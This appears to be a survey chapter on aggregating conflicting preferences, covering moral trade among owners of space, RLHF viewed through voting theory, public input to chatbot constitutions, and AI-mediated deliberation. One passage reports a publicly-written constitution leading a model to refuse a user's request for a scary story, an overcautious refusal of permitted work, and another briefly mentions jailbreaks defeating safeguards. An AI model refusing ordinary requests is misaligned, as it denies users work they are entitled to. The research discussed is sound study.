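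Banning threats is the obvious remedy, but existing law is only a partial model. Blackmail laws typically cover threats to harm the victim, while Alice is threatening to harm animals. Banning the worst acts themselves might work better. *AI 2040*, AI Futures Project's recommended plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040, has a supplement on governing space that says even advanced AI might need time to define torture and slavery precisely. A commenter under *AI 2040 Plan A* welcomes this admission and points to one of the supplement's underlying questions, what exactly counts as a negative experience.

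An AI that enforces everyone's contracts could also refuse to enforce threats, but it would first have to recognise them. If Alice loves meat and would have farmed animals anyway, asking Bob to pay her to stop is an ordinary trade. If she takes up farming only so that Bob will pay her to stop, she is extorting him. To tell the difference, the AI has to know what she would have done if Bob hadn't cared, so it faces Ord's problem of counterfactual trust again. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit they have not looked into threats in much depth. They add that researchers are reluctant to publish on the subject because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

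### When trade is enough

Whether trade would produce a mostly-great future, meaning one with at least half the value of the best feasible future, depends on which moral view is correct. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether that view sets an upper limit on value, how heavily it counts bad things, and whether it subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit or counts the two separately. The table gives their verdicts.

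| The correct moral view | If people carry out some threats | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit, bad subtracted first, bad things not especially weighty | Likely | Likely |
| Upper limit, bad subtracted first, bad things very weighty | Unlikely | Likely |
| Upper limit, good and bad counted separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| No upper limit, bad things not especially weighty | Uncertain, and unlikely unless the view combines well with others | Unlikely |
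| No upper limit, bad things very weighty | Unlikely | Unlikely |

If the value a group can get from resources has a low enough limit, the group can approach that limit with a small part of the universe, which other groups can spare. If value grows in proportion to resources without limit, a group that controls 1% of the universe gets about 1% of what it wants unless it finds a hybrid good.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also roughly estimate how much an unlimited view might control. If one person in a thousand has altruistic values, such people might make up 1% of those whose wants keep growing in proportion to resources. Even if they all agreed with one another, they would then hold about 1% of that group's resources.

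Many more people might want unlimited resources once they are rich. Someone who now wants a comfortable home and a safe family might trade away a claim to a distant galaxy for little in return. After a few centuries of plenty, the same person might want as many galaxies as they can get. Bargaining early could therefore satisfy more people than bargaining late.

MacAskill had earlier estimated that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it could be. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, he raises this to 5–10%, citing partial moral agreement and trade as the main reasons for optimism. The new estimate is his personal judgement and leaves aside futures with enormous suffering.

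### Goods that everyone values a little

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) is more hopeful about people who value resources in proportion to the amount, though it says hybrid goods can't help them much. Two people who each control a galaxy can at most double what they get, and a hundredfold gain would require one good that was nearly ideal for a hundred different value systems.

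The follow-up looks instead at goods that everyone values slightly. Imagine a million people who each own a galaxy and can fill it with either simulated copies of themselves or happy civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own copies at 1,000 and a galaxy of happy civilisations at 1, and doesn't care about other people's copies. If they act alone, everyone makes copies and gets 1,000. If they all switch to happy civilisations, each gets a million, because everyone values happy civilisations in any galaxy.

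The gain from switching depends on how many people take part. If Ada, Ben and Chen were the only owners, switching would give each of them 3 instead of 1,000. With these values, switching benefits them only if more than a thousand people take part, which is why Forethought favours spreading power widely.

It also depends on cooperation. If everyone else switches, a person who goes on making copies gets 999,999 + 1,000 = 1,000,999, slightly more than by joining in. A contract that takes effect only if everybody signs would remove this temptation, but one stubborn or confused person could block it. If the contract allows 10% to stay out, everyone hopes to be in the 10%. People might even alter their own minds to stop caring about happy civilisations, so that nobody would ask them to contribute.

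Forethought therefore prefers a government that can tax people to fund goods they vote for. But voters might choose to punish wrongdoers excessively, or to leave vast regions of space empty. People also might not respond to the bargain at all, since today they seem to spend a fairly fixed part of their income on moral causes, however much good each dollar does. And if the scheme worked perfectly, all million galaxies would end up serving a common target, which would undo the division of the universe.

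### Who gets what to begin with

Before anyone can trade, the AI must decide who owns what. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) think this initial division matters less than it seems. Rockefeller and Carnegie gained enormous early advantages in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Trade moves resources to whoever values them most, and an owner who hoards them gives others a reason to invent substitutes. Goldstein and Salib oppose common ownership because it weakens the incentive to use resources well. They also oppose dividing space equally among all persons, which would create so many owners that any large project could stall. They prefer medium-sized holdings, even if these go to whoever arrives first.

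Goldstein and Salib are right that the first owners need not keep their advantage. But the person who will pay most for something may just be the richest. Goldstein and Salib themselves cite an economic theorem that, under ideal conditions, markets can reach any efficient allocation from a suitable starting point. So the AI can't use efficiency to choose the starting point. People have replaced oil with other energy sources for some uses, but a civilisation that has run out of all usable energy has no substitute.

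*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a forum post, objects to the epilogue of *AI 2040*, in which wealth held before advanced AI becomes lasting ownership of galaxies. Living longer takes more energy, so the owner of one galaxy might die a thousand times sooner than the owner of a thousand. Handing out claims widely and letting people sell them might not prevent this inequality. Russia gave its citizens shares in state companies after the Soviet collapse, and within a decade a few people controlled many of the firms because most citizens had sold their shares cheaply.

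The post suggests a ban on selling one's share. But that would stop utilitarians from buying distant galaxies from people who had no use for them, and such trades were what made division attractive. Another suggestion is to allocate only the nearest thousand light-years now and leave more distant regions for later rounds. A reader replied that people would clone themselves to claim more. The post's author would count clones as one person, but someone could still raise a thousand children to share their values.

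Even equal shares can be counted in two ways, by person or by view. Suppose that eight people in ten want Garden, one wants Stars and one wants Bliss. Garden's supporters get 80% of the universe if each person gets an equal share, but 33% if each view does. If Stars' supporters then split into two movements that want slightly different starships, counting by view gives them half the universe between them. Tomasik's method would instead divide the universe according to who would win a fight.

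People could try to bargain over the shares, but somebody would have to decide what happens if that bargaining fails too. Forethought notes that agreement might be easier now, while nobody knows what they would value after long reflection. That uncertainty would make people warier of favouring their present views, but they already know how rich they are and how many others agree with them, so supporters of Garden would want the AI to count people, and supporters of Stars would want it to count views.

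## Language models trained on pooled human ratings

Companies already merge conflicting preferences when they train one chatbot on many people's judgments. If a user asks whether to move an ageing parent into a care home, for example, some people prefer a gentle answer, some a blunt one, and some an answer that begins with duty to one's family. Halpern and colleagues survey recent work that uses voting theory to find out which rule this training applies to combine those preferences.

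### From paired comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard method, and all the leading laboratories use it, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026). Raters first read a prompt and two possible answers, then pick the answer they prefer without saying how strongly they prefer it.

The company then trains a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score. The scores have to predict the raters' choices through the Bradley–Terry formula:

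chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(A's score − B's score)).

If answers A and B have equal scores, the formula predicts an even split of choices between them. If A is 1 point ahead, it predicts that 73% of choices will go to A, and if A is 2 points ahead, 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. If A and B are the only answers and 60% of raters prefer A, A's score ends up about 0.4 points higher than B's.

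Finally, the company trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, this multiplies the model's old probability of giving each answer by e^(strength × score), where the company sets the strength, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the model used to give A and B equally often. At strength 1, it gives A 60% of the time, as the raters would. At strength 10, the odds are 1.5¹⁰ to 1, or about 58 to 1, so the 40% who prefer B almost never get the answer they want. Halpern and colleagues cite several studies in which training amplified majority views and made a model's answers less varied.

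The Bradley–Terry formula would suit raters who all had the same opinion and sometimes picked the wrong answer by accident. When raters' opinions differ, the scores describe someone who doesn't exist. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls this person a "mythical user".

### The Borda rule inside the reward model

Suppose three raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and two others rank them B, C, A. The Borda rule gives 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place, so an answer's total equals the number of head-to-head comparisons it wins across the five raters.

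| Answer | Points from the three raters | Points from the two raters | Total | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 | 60% |
| B | 3 | 4 | 7 | 70% |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 | 20% |

B wins, although A beats B by 3 votes to 2 and also beats C by 3 to 2.

A reward model trained on these five raters would also put B first. This follows if the company has unlimited data, shows raters every pair equally often, and lets the reward model give each answer any score. If the scores predict too few wins for B, raising B's score fits the data better, and if they predict too many, lowering it does. At the best fit, each answer's predicted share of wins therefore equals its actual share. Answers with higher scores have higher predicted shares, so the scores rank the answers by their actual shares, which is the Borda ranking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this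 for preference learning from people who disagree, in *Distributional Preference Learning*. The key equation in the proof goes back to a 1929 paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

In the example, the best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. They predict that 58% of raters prefer B to A and 82% prefer B to C, but the actual figures are 40% and 100%. The errors cancel out, so B's predicted average across the two comparisons is the correct 70%.

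B may be the right choice, since everyone ranks it first or second, while two of the five raters rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda rule favours widely acceptable answers over those that a narrow majority likes best, and that critics think this rewards blandness. Which answer is better for the five raters depends on how strongly they feel, which they weren't asked.

Many companies replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before they fit the scores. This can also change the winner, because the reward model then ranks answers by how many rivals they beat (the Copeland rule). A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so A wins.

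### Near-copies

Suppose C is B with one clumsy sentence added. If the company had left C out, A would have won by 3 votes to 2. With C included, B wins, because all five raters prefer B to C and this gives B five pairwise wins. Adding a clumsier copy of A makes A the winner again, with 11 points to B's 9 when the four places are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. These changes in the winner break Arrow's independence condition, since nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

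Near-copies are a bigger problem for chatbots than for elections, because the answers that raters compare usually come from a language model, which may produce dozens of versions of one idea and only two of another. The number of versions then affects the scores, even though it depends more on how the model writes than on what anyone prefers.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) propose giving less weight to answers that have many close neighbours. They prove that adding a near-copy then hardly changes the other answers' scores, and in an experiment with neural networks, near-copies affected the standard method significantly more than theirs. Their proof assumes that preferences change gradually as answers change, so that raters are almost evenly split between two near-identical answers. The five raters all prefer B to C, so the guarantee doesn't apply here.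 Even if A had half the weight and B and C a quarter each, B would still be slightly ahead. The company must also choose a measure of similarity, and with a poor one, two answers that differ only by the word "not" might count as copies.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

The Borda rule at least satisfies the Pareto condition, since an answer that everyone prefers to another always gets more points. But a real reward model also has to score answers that no rater has seen, so it computes scores from an answer's features instead of scoring each answer independently. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a model can fail the Pareto condition even when it fits the data as well as possible.

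In rough outline, every answer in their example has two features, detail and warmth. Sixty per cent of raters value an answer by adding the two together, while the other 40 per cent want as little detail as possible and don't care about warmth. The reward model must use a weighted sum of the two features.

| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 3 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
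| Medium | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Short | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Short, reworded | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.01 | −0.99 |

The two groups disagree 60 to 40 about every pair of the first three answers, so the best-fitting scores for these answers are evenly spaced, with Long at the top. The answers' levels of detail are also evenly spaced, so the reward model fits best by scoring detail alone and ignoring warmth. It then scores the reworded short answer below the original, although all the raters prefer the reworded one. In the full example, each of the first three answers has a near-copy and the company fits the scores to all six, but the near-copies are so similar to the originals that the weights hardly change.

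The theorem covers the Bradley–Terry formula and many other ways of penalising wrong predictions. It shows that a reversal can happen but doesn't estimate how often. A weighted sum of fixed features is also much simpler than the large neural networks that companies use, but *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proves that the problem can still occur with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and some small neural networks. Hollender and Kraiczy explain that disagreement among raters keeps the weights from growing very large. Training therefore puts the limited weight where it improves the fit most, and accounting for a tiny difference that everyone agrees about improves the fit very little.

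Hollender and Kraiczy also show that the best-fitting weighted sum never reverses a unanimous preference if the comparisons cover every direction of difference between answers equally and the two answers always differ by the same amount. Real datasets are far from meeting these conditions, though a company could get closer by choosing and reweighting comparisons. Even with ideal data, the scores can contradict majorities, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is always bad. If 51% of people want one thing and 49% want another, a strict majority rule gives the 49% nothing, and a company might prefer a compromise.

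Large groups of raters are rarely unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when a company judges answers by a short list of written principles, because one answer may well be better than another on every principle. An answer that is both less helpful and more toxic than another could then still get a higher score.

In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) fitted a weighted sum to real ratings. They let each answer's score differ from the sum by a small correction, and required the corrected scores to respect unanimous preferences and as many majority preferences as possible. They then scored new answers with the weighted sum alone. On a dataset that recorded each rater's choices separately, this sum violated unanimous and majority preferences about 16% less often than one fitted in the standard way. Most of the violations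 remained, so the standard method's failures occur with real ratings as well as specially built examples, at least for reward models this simple.

### What comparisons reveal about strength

An AI that adds up utilities needs to know how strongly people feel, and comparisons give it only indirect evidence. A rater torn between two answers will pick each about half the time, while one with a strong preference will nearly always pick the same answer. If a company asked one rater the same question many times, it could estimate the strength of that rater's preference. But it usually pools single answers from many raters, so it can't tell whether an even split comes from people who don't care or from people who care a lot and disagree.

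Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1. A fifth of users value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, and the rest value A at 0 and B at 0.1. The minority almost always pick A, while the majority pick B only 62% of the time because they barely care. A therefore wins about half the comparisons, as it would if every user were indifferent. Yet A's average utility is 0.2 and B's is 0.08. Adding more raters would not reveal this difference if each of them compared the answers only once.

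Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which pooling ratings does harm. A company trains a chatbot to help school students apply to college. Most of its customers are well off and prefer other information to advice about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less often. This makes it slightly more useful to most students but far less useful to those who need the money.

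Gölz and colleagues calculated how much average utility a method can lose in the worst case. They assume each rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula with their own utilities multiplied by a number β, which measures how reliably people pick the answer they prefer. The table gives the best achievable average utility divided by what the method achieves, so 1 means no loss.

| β | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 | Worst case for any method, at least | Worst case for RLHF, at most |
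|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5 | 25 |

The possible loss grows as raters become more reliable, because their mistakes reveal how strong their preferences are. The figures assume that each rater makes one comparison, data is unlimited, and the company doesn't limit how much the model changes.

In practice, companies penalise large changes to the model during training, and Gölz and colleagues found that RLHF can then do much worse, with a loss that grows exponentially in β. In their example with three answers, raters nearly always compare one of the first two with the third, so the scores fit those comparisons well and the comparison between the first two badly. The model hardly ever wrote the third answer before training, and the penalty keeps that answer rare. Training therefore mostly shifts the model between the first two answers,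 and the scores favour the wrong one.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential loss to this mismatch between the answers raters compare and the answers the model tends to write. If the two match, a version of RLHF that caps the scores does as well as any method can, up to a constant factor. Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both papers, and the second is considerably more favorable to RLHF. But it still measures only the average, so the Pell Grant chatbot would count as a success if well-off students gained enough in total.

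The same question arises for public chatbot rankings. The website Chatbot Arena asks users to compare answers from two anonymous models, then ranks the models with the Bradley–Terry formula. Gölz and colleagues point out that the top model may therefore be much less useful on average than one below it, and that the ranking can depend on which models the site pairs most often.

Halpern and colleagues describe work showing that asking each person for two comparisons can be enough to work out which kinds of preferences exist and how common each is, under certain assumptions about how those preferences are structured. A company could then maximise the sum of people's utilities, their product, or the utility of the worst-off group. It would still have to choose among these, and it would need a common scale for different people's utilities, which Gölz and colleagues assume.

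### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback trains a program to predict which of any two answers people would prefer, rather than to score each answer separately. It then trains the language model so that no rival model's answers would be preferred to its own more than half the time. In practice, the model learns by competing with versions of itself.

With the five raters, a Nash-trained model always gives A, because a majority prefers A to each of the other two answers, while RLHF favours B. When majority preferences form a cycle, a Nash-trained model varies its answers, because for every answer there is another that a majority prefers.

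Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning's worst-case loss is exactly the minimum in the table, with or without a penalty for changing the model. In their proof, the trained model must at least tie with every other permitted model in comparisons, including the one with the highest average utility. A model that ties with that one can't be too far behind it in utility.

This makes Nash learning the safest choice for a company that cares about average utility and doesn't know how strongly people feel, but it can still do worse than RLHF. Suppose the three raters who prefer A value it at 1 and B at 0.9, while the other two value B at 1 and A at 0. The average utility is 0.6 for A and 0.94 for B. Nash learning gives everyone A, while the Borda rule, which favors compromise, would have served the group better.

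### Whose ratings count

The five raters had equal influence because each judged every pair. In a real dataset, some people contribute more judgments than others, and most users contribute none. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* derives how this affects each person's influence, assuming that people's utilities are weighted sums of an answer's features and that the trained model later faces the same mix of questions as the raters did. The model then has the same effect on everyone's expected welfare as if, for each question, it picked one of that question's raters at random and copied their choice. If 80% of the ratings come from one country, the rater picked is from that country 80% of the time, whatever its share of the users. The result holds for a model that follows the fitted probabilities. Optimising more strongly, as in the example with strength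 10, would give the majority even more influence.

The paper then estimates the preferences of 2,387 people from their choices between chatbot answers, and calculates how well different training methods would serve each of them. Some people end up worse off than if the model had picked between answers at random, both with RLHF and when the model maximises the sum of everyone's utilities. Requiring that nobody's welfare fall below a chosen level prevents this, but it lowers average welfare, mainly because meeting a few people's wishes leaves everyone else worse off. These results are calculated from a simplified description of the answers, with 15 features, rather than measured on a chatbot in use.

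Siththaranjan and colleagues tested whether a reward model can detect disagreement among raters. They used a dataset in which some raters were told to prefer helpful answers and others to prefer answers that refused harmful requests, and they hid from the model which instructions each rater had followed. Their model predicted a range of scores for each answer instead of one score, and the range showed where the two goals conflicted. It did not show how to resolve the conflict, so the researchers chose to rank answers cautiously, giving more weight to the low end of the range. This made the model much less likely to favour harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards.

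### Whether one model can satisfy every group

Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mission Impossible* that no training method could make one model acceptable to everyone. In their framework, each group judges every possible action in a given situation to be either acceptable or unacceptable. They assume that each group's judgments are consistent, that two groups disagree about at least one action, and that the model can't avoid the disagreement by refusing to answer.

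The conclusion doesn't follow from these assumptions. Suppose someone asks for a dinner recipe, and one group accepts pork while another doesn't. If both groups accept lentils, a model that always suggests lentils satisfies everyone, even though the groups disagree about pork. The argument needs the stronger assumption that in some situation, no action is acceptable to every group. The conclusion is then true, but it merely restates the assumption. How often such situations arise is an empirical question about people.

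Habib and colleagues also consider groups that each accept only their own favourite action. They say that a model that maximises overall welfare must choose each action equally often, so every group sometimes gets an action it finds unacceptable. But if welfare is the share of groups that find the action acceptable, every choice among the favourites gives the same total, so the model could always choose one group's favourite and satisfy that group completely. It has to fail every group only if the designers require equal treatment.

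A third version of the argument is more useful because it allows for partial satisfaction. Suppose each group rates its favourite action 1 and every other action 0.1, and needs an average of at least 0.5. If two groups share the model equally, each gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, which is enough. With three groups, each gets only 0.4, so adding a third group can leave all of them dissatisfied. A compromise that everyone rated 0.6 would satisfy all three, but the argument assumes that there isn't one.

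Habib and colleagues recommend asking people which answers they could accept, as well as which of two answers they prefer. This seems sensible even though their first argument fails. If one group ranks pork first and lentils second, and the other ranks fish first and lentils second, a model trained to give people their favourites might never suggest lentils, which both groups would eat.

A company can also let a model's answers depend on which groups a user belongs to, such as an age group and a country, as Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) propose in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. The groups may overlap, but the company must define them in advance. Each group then gets the same worst-case guarantee that Nash learning gives the population as a whole. They tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for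 training. For the worst-served group, the best single choice or mixture of coffees was on average 1.28 times as good as what Nash learning provided and 1.08 times as good as what their method provided.

Halpern and colleagues warn that a chatbot fitted to each user may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. Coffee is also an easy case, because one group's choice doesn't affect another's. But if the model is advising a government on a law, or choosing between Garden and Stars, all the groups have to live with the same answer.

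## Public input and AI mediation

If all the groups have to live with the same answer, it helps to know which answers they could all accept. To find out, some research teams have had the public vote on rules for a chatbot, and another used a language model to draft statements that a divided group might endorse.

### Voting on a chatbot's rules

In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the research organisation Collective Intelligence Project let members of the public write the rules for a language model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They admitted only people who had recently read about or discussed generative AI, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data.

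The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, and participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that no rule could achieve, such as keeping the AI up to date with current events, which left 275.

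To choose among these statements, the researchers grouped participants who voted alike, which gave two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. For each statement, they multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other that agreed, and they kept the statements with the highest products. They set the cut-off at 0.723 only to match the number of distinct ideas (95) in Anthropic's own list of rules.

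The table applies the rule to three imaginary statements.

| Larger group agreeing | Smaller group agreeing | All participants agreeing | Product | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |
| 90% | 80% | 86% | 0.72 | No |
| 99% | 70% | 89% | 0.69 | No |

The third statement has the most support overall but fails because too few people in the smaller group agree with it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which understates the protection for the smaller group. Neither group's support can exceed 100%, so a statement needed at least 72.3% support in each group.

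But the rule protects only the groups the software finds. A religious minority spread across both groups could lose every vote. The score also falls as the number of groups rises, so a statement that 90% of every group supports scores 0.81 with two groups and 0.59 with five.

Two of the statements that failed for lack of consensus were opposites supplied by the researchers. One put the common good above individual preferences and rights, and the other put individual liberty and personal responsibility above collective welfare. Other statements failed because few people in either group liked them, including one that AI should have emotions and one that it should be an ordained minister.

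The finished list, which AI researchers call a constitution, has 75 principles. Most describe qualities the AI should show, such as honesty, respect and clarity. The opposed pair, which was left out, bears more directly on a choice between Garden and Stars than almost any principle on the list.

Huang and colleagues found little polarisation in the votes and suggest that public participation could overcome partisan divides. They may be right about chatbots, but few people would vote against a chatbot being respectful, and the votes don't measure how much respect anyone would give up for honesty. The researchers left the model to resolve such conflicts and gave every principle the same weight, although some probably matter more to people than others.

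### What the public's rules did to the model

The researchers applied the rules using Constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model chooses which of two answers better fits a written principle, and these choices replace human ratings. They trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

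The two models did equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Human raters found the models about equally helpful and judged Anthropic's slightly more harmless, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

On surveys of political opinion, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative than the other model's, for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the public model more often declined to give an opinion. People can hold strong views on a question and, without contradicting themselves, want a chatbot not to give an opinion on it, but agreeing on that doesn't bring their own views any closer together.

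One principle was to choose the "least scary" answer. When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the public's model refused, while Anthropic's wrote one. The voters may only have meant that a chatbot shouldn't frighten people who don't want to be frightened, but nobody asked them about this case. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people can accept a principle but disagree about how to apply it, and they suggest showing participants examples of a model's behaviour.

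### Where OpenAI's rules and the public parted

For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all able to read English, each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on contentious subjects. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their rankings. OpenAI wanted to compare their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. A language model ranked the same answers based on its interpretation of the Spec, which the participants never read.

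People agreed with this model about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement is hard to interpret. OpenAI notes that the ranking model had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect that training, and a different model might have produced a higher or lower figure.

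OpenAI then looked for changes to the Spec that would reduce the disagreements. In one method, a reasoning model proposed changes and tested whether they improved agreement. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes. The researcher noticed that people wanted the chatbot in one conversation to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed.

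OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) summarises what happened to three of the proposals.

| What participants wanted | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| Persuasive political content for a broad audience | Clarified that the Spec allows it, whatever the topic, politician or party |
| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | Rejected because of the risk of mass targeting |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred until it had done more work on safeguards |

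The first change appears in the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). The same edition forbids writing a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, and still limits erotica to special contexts, such as educational or medical ones.

OpenAI had a reasonable ground for overruling participants on tailoring political answers to users. They judged each answer on its own, so nothing prompted them to consider what would happen if millions of voters received personalised propaganda. But the company still decided which of the public's wishes to discount. It also didn't show participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have thought the proposals reflected their views. Lawfare reports that leading developers still design their systems according to the views of a handful of employees, and a survey does little to change that if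 those employees can set aside its results.

### Averaging the reasons

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) contains more of the same participants' responses. After ranking the answers to a prompt, participants rated six criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. After cleaning, the data contained about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

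An answer's score is the sum of the points for each criterion it meets, divided by the highest total any answer could get. A criterion is worth

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4).

A criterion's score is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so its weight grows slowly as more people rate it. A criterion that 16 people rate 5 on average is worth 5 × 2 = 10 points, the same as one that only its author rated, at 10. The average also hides disagreement. If half the raters choose 10 and half choose −10, the criterion is worth 0 points, the same as if everyone had rated it 0.

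Averages can also produce contradictory instructions. One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny, in which a man has several wives, in rural Senegal. One criterion was against adding moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was in favour of including the Islamic context. The average rating was positive for each, although an answer can't easily meet both.

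Hitzig and colleagues therefore made a shorter version that keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. For the polygyny question, these include a neutral tone and cited facts about the economic advantages, but neither of the conflicting criteria. They acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant perspectives among their participants.

They tested both versions on 982 people, most of whom had taken part in the original study. Each version gave the higher score to the answer a person preferred a little over 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Both versions matched the group's average ranking more often, putting about three quarters of the pairs in the right order. The short version, which left out the conflicts, did as well as the long one. But the average ranking is a poor test of what people who disagreed lost by that omission, because averaging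 already obscures their views.

*Beyond Preferences* (2026), from the same month, automates more of the work. Its method, Grounded Constitutional AI, condenses people's general statements about how AI should behave, and the reasons they gave for rating particular answers, into a short constitution. The reasons could help with cases like the scary story because they show what a person had in mind. Condensing thousands of them still requires deciding which ones are representative.

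### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

In all these studies, people voted or rated alone. Tessler et al. (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, put people in small groups and had an AI mediate between them. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought people could reach agreement by exchanging reasons on equal terms. It is designed to write a statement that gets as much approval from the group as possible. The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom and covered social and political issues.

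Each member first writes down an opinion. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts many candidate statements for the group. A reward model then uses each member's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates. This spares people from reading dozens of drafts, but the first round of selection relies on predicted rankings instead of members' own.

The machine combines the predicted rankings with the Schulze method, a voting rule that always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. If three candidates form a cycle, the rule in effect drops the narrowest majority. Suppose seven people prefer A to B by 5 to 2, B to C by 5 to 2, and C to A by 4 to 3. The rule drops the 4 to 3 result, so A wins.

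Finally, the members criticise the winning statement in writing, and the language model drafts new versions that take account of the criticisms. The machine chooses among these in the same way.

The Schulze method would produce a three-way tie between the worlds Ada, Ben and Chen prefer, because every majority in their cycle is 2 to 1. The machine could instead write a fourth option, such as that everyone should be free to live in the kind of world they like best, and all three people might well endorse it.

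### Endorsing a statement and agreeing on values

Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. People judged the AI's statements clearer and better at presenting the majority's position, but the AI's and the mediators' statements didn't differ significantly in how well they included the minority's position.

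Groups were also less divided after AI mediation, whereas people who only read one another's opinions remained as divided as before. Tessler et al. found the same pattern in a citizens' assembly whose members reflected the country's demographics.

A statement can win approval by being vague. Ada, Ben and Chen would probably all endorse "the future should let people flourish", since each could take it to describe their own favourite world. Even the more specific statement about freedom might leave much unresolved. Ada may assume that it keeps starships out of the sky over Garden, while Ben assumes that he can launch them from anywhere. A machine designed to win approval may leave out the question of whether starships can fly over Garden.

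The results count partly against this worry. Participants rated the AI's statements as more informative than the human ones, which would be unlikely if the AI had offered only platitudes. The reduced division is better evidence than the approval, because it concerns people's own positions on the question and not just their opinion of a text. But division may also have fallen because a statement that presented the majority's position especially well led the minority to give way without being persuaded. Asking people some weeks later to choose between specific policies would be a stronger test of whether they had really come to agree.

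*Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. People who argue face to face may come to trust one another, and a well-drafted text can't replace that trust. In a dispute over a whole universe, trust might matter more than the wording, since people would have to live with the decision long after the discussion. But eight billion people can't meet face to face, and the machine's procedure could at least work for many small groups at once.

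### Whether preferences are the wrong material

Some researchers think that preferences, however carefully collected, are the wrong starting point. Tan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a ranking records a conclusion without the reasons and values behind it. They also point out that ratings often measure something narrower than what designers need to know. Someone who picks the more helpful of two answers may not think that the AI should give that answer, all things considered. It is therefore a mistake to add up such ratings as though they were overall preferences.

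This is why they favour negotiated standards that suit each system's social role. People can often say what makes a good tutor or a good assistant even if they disagree about the purpose of life. The result should be something that everyone with a stake can accept, rather than whatever scores highest when people's preferences are added up.

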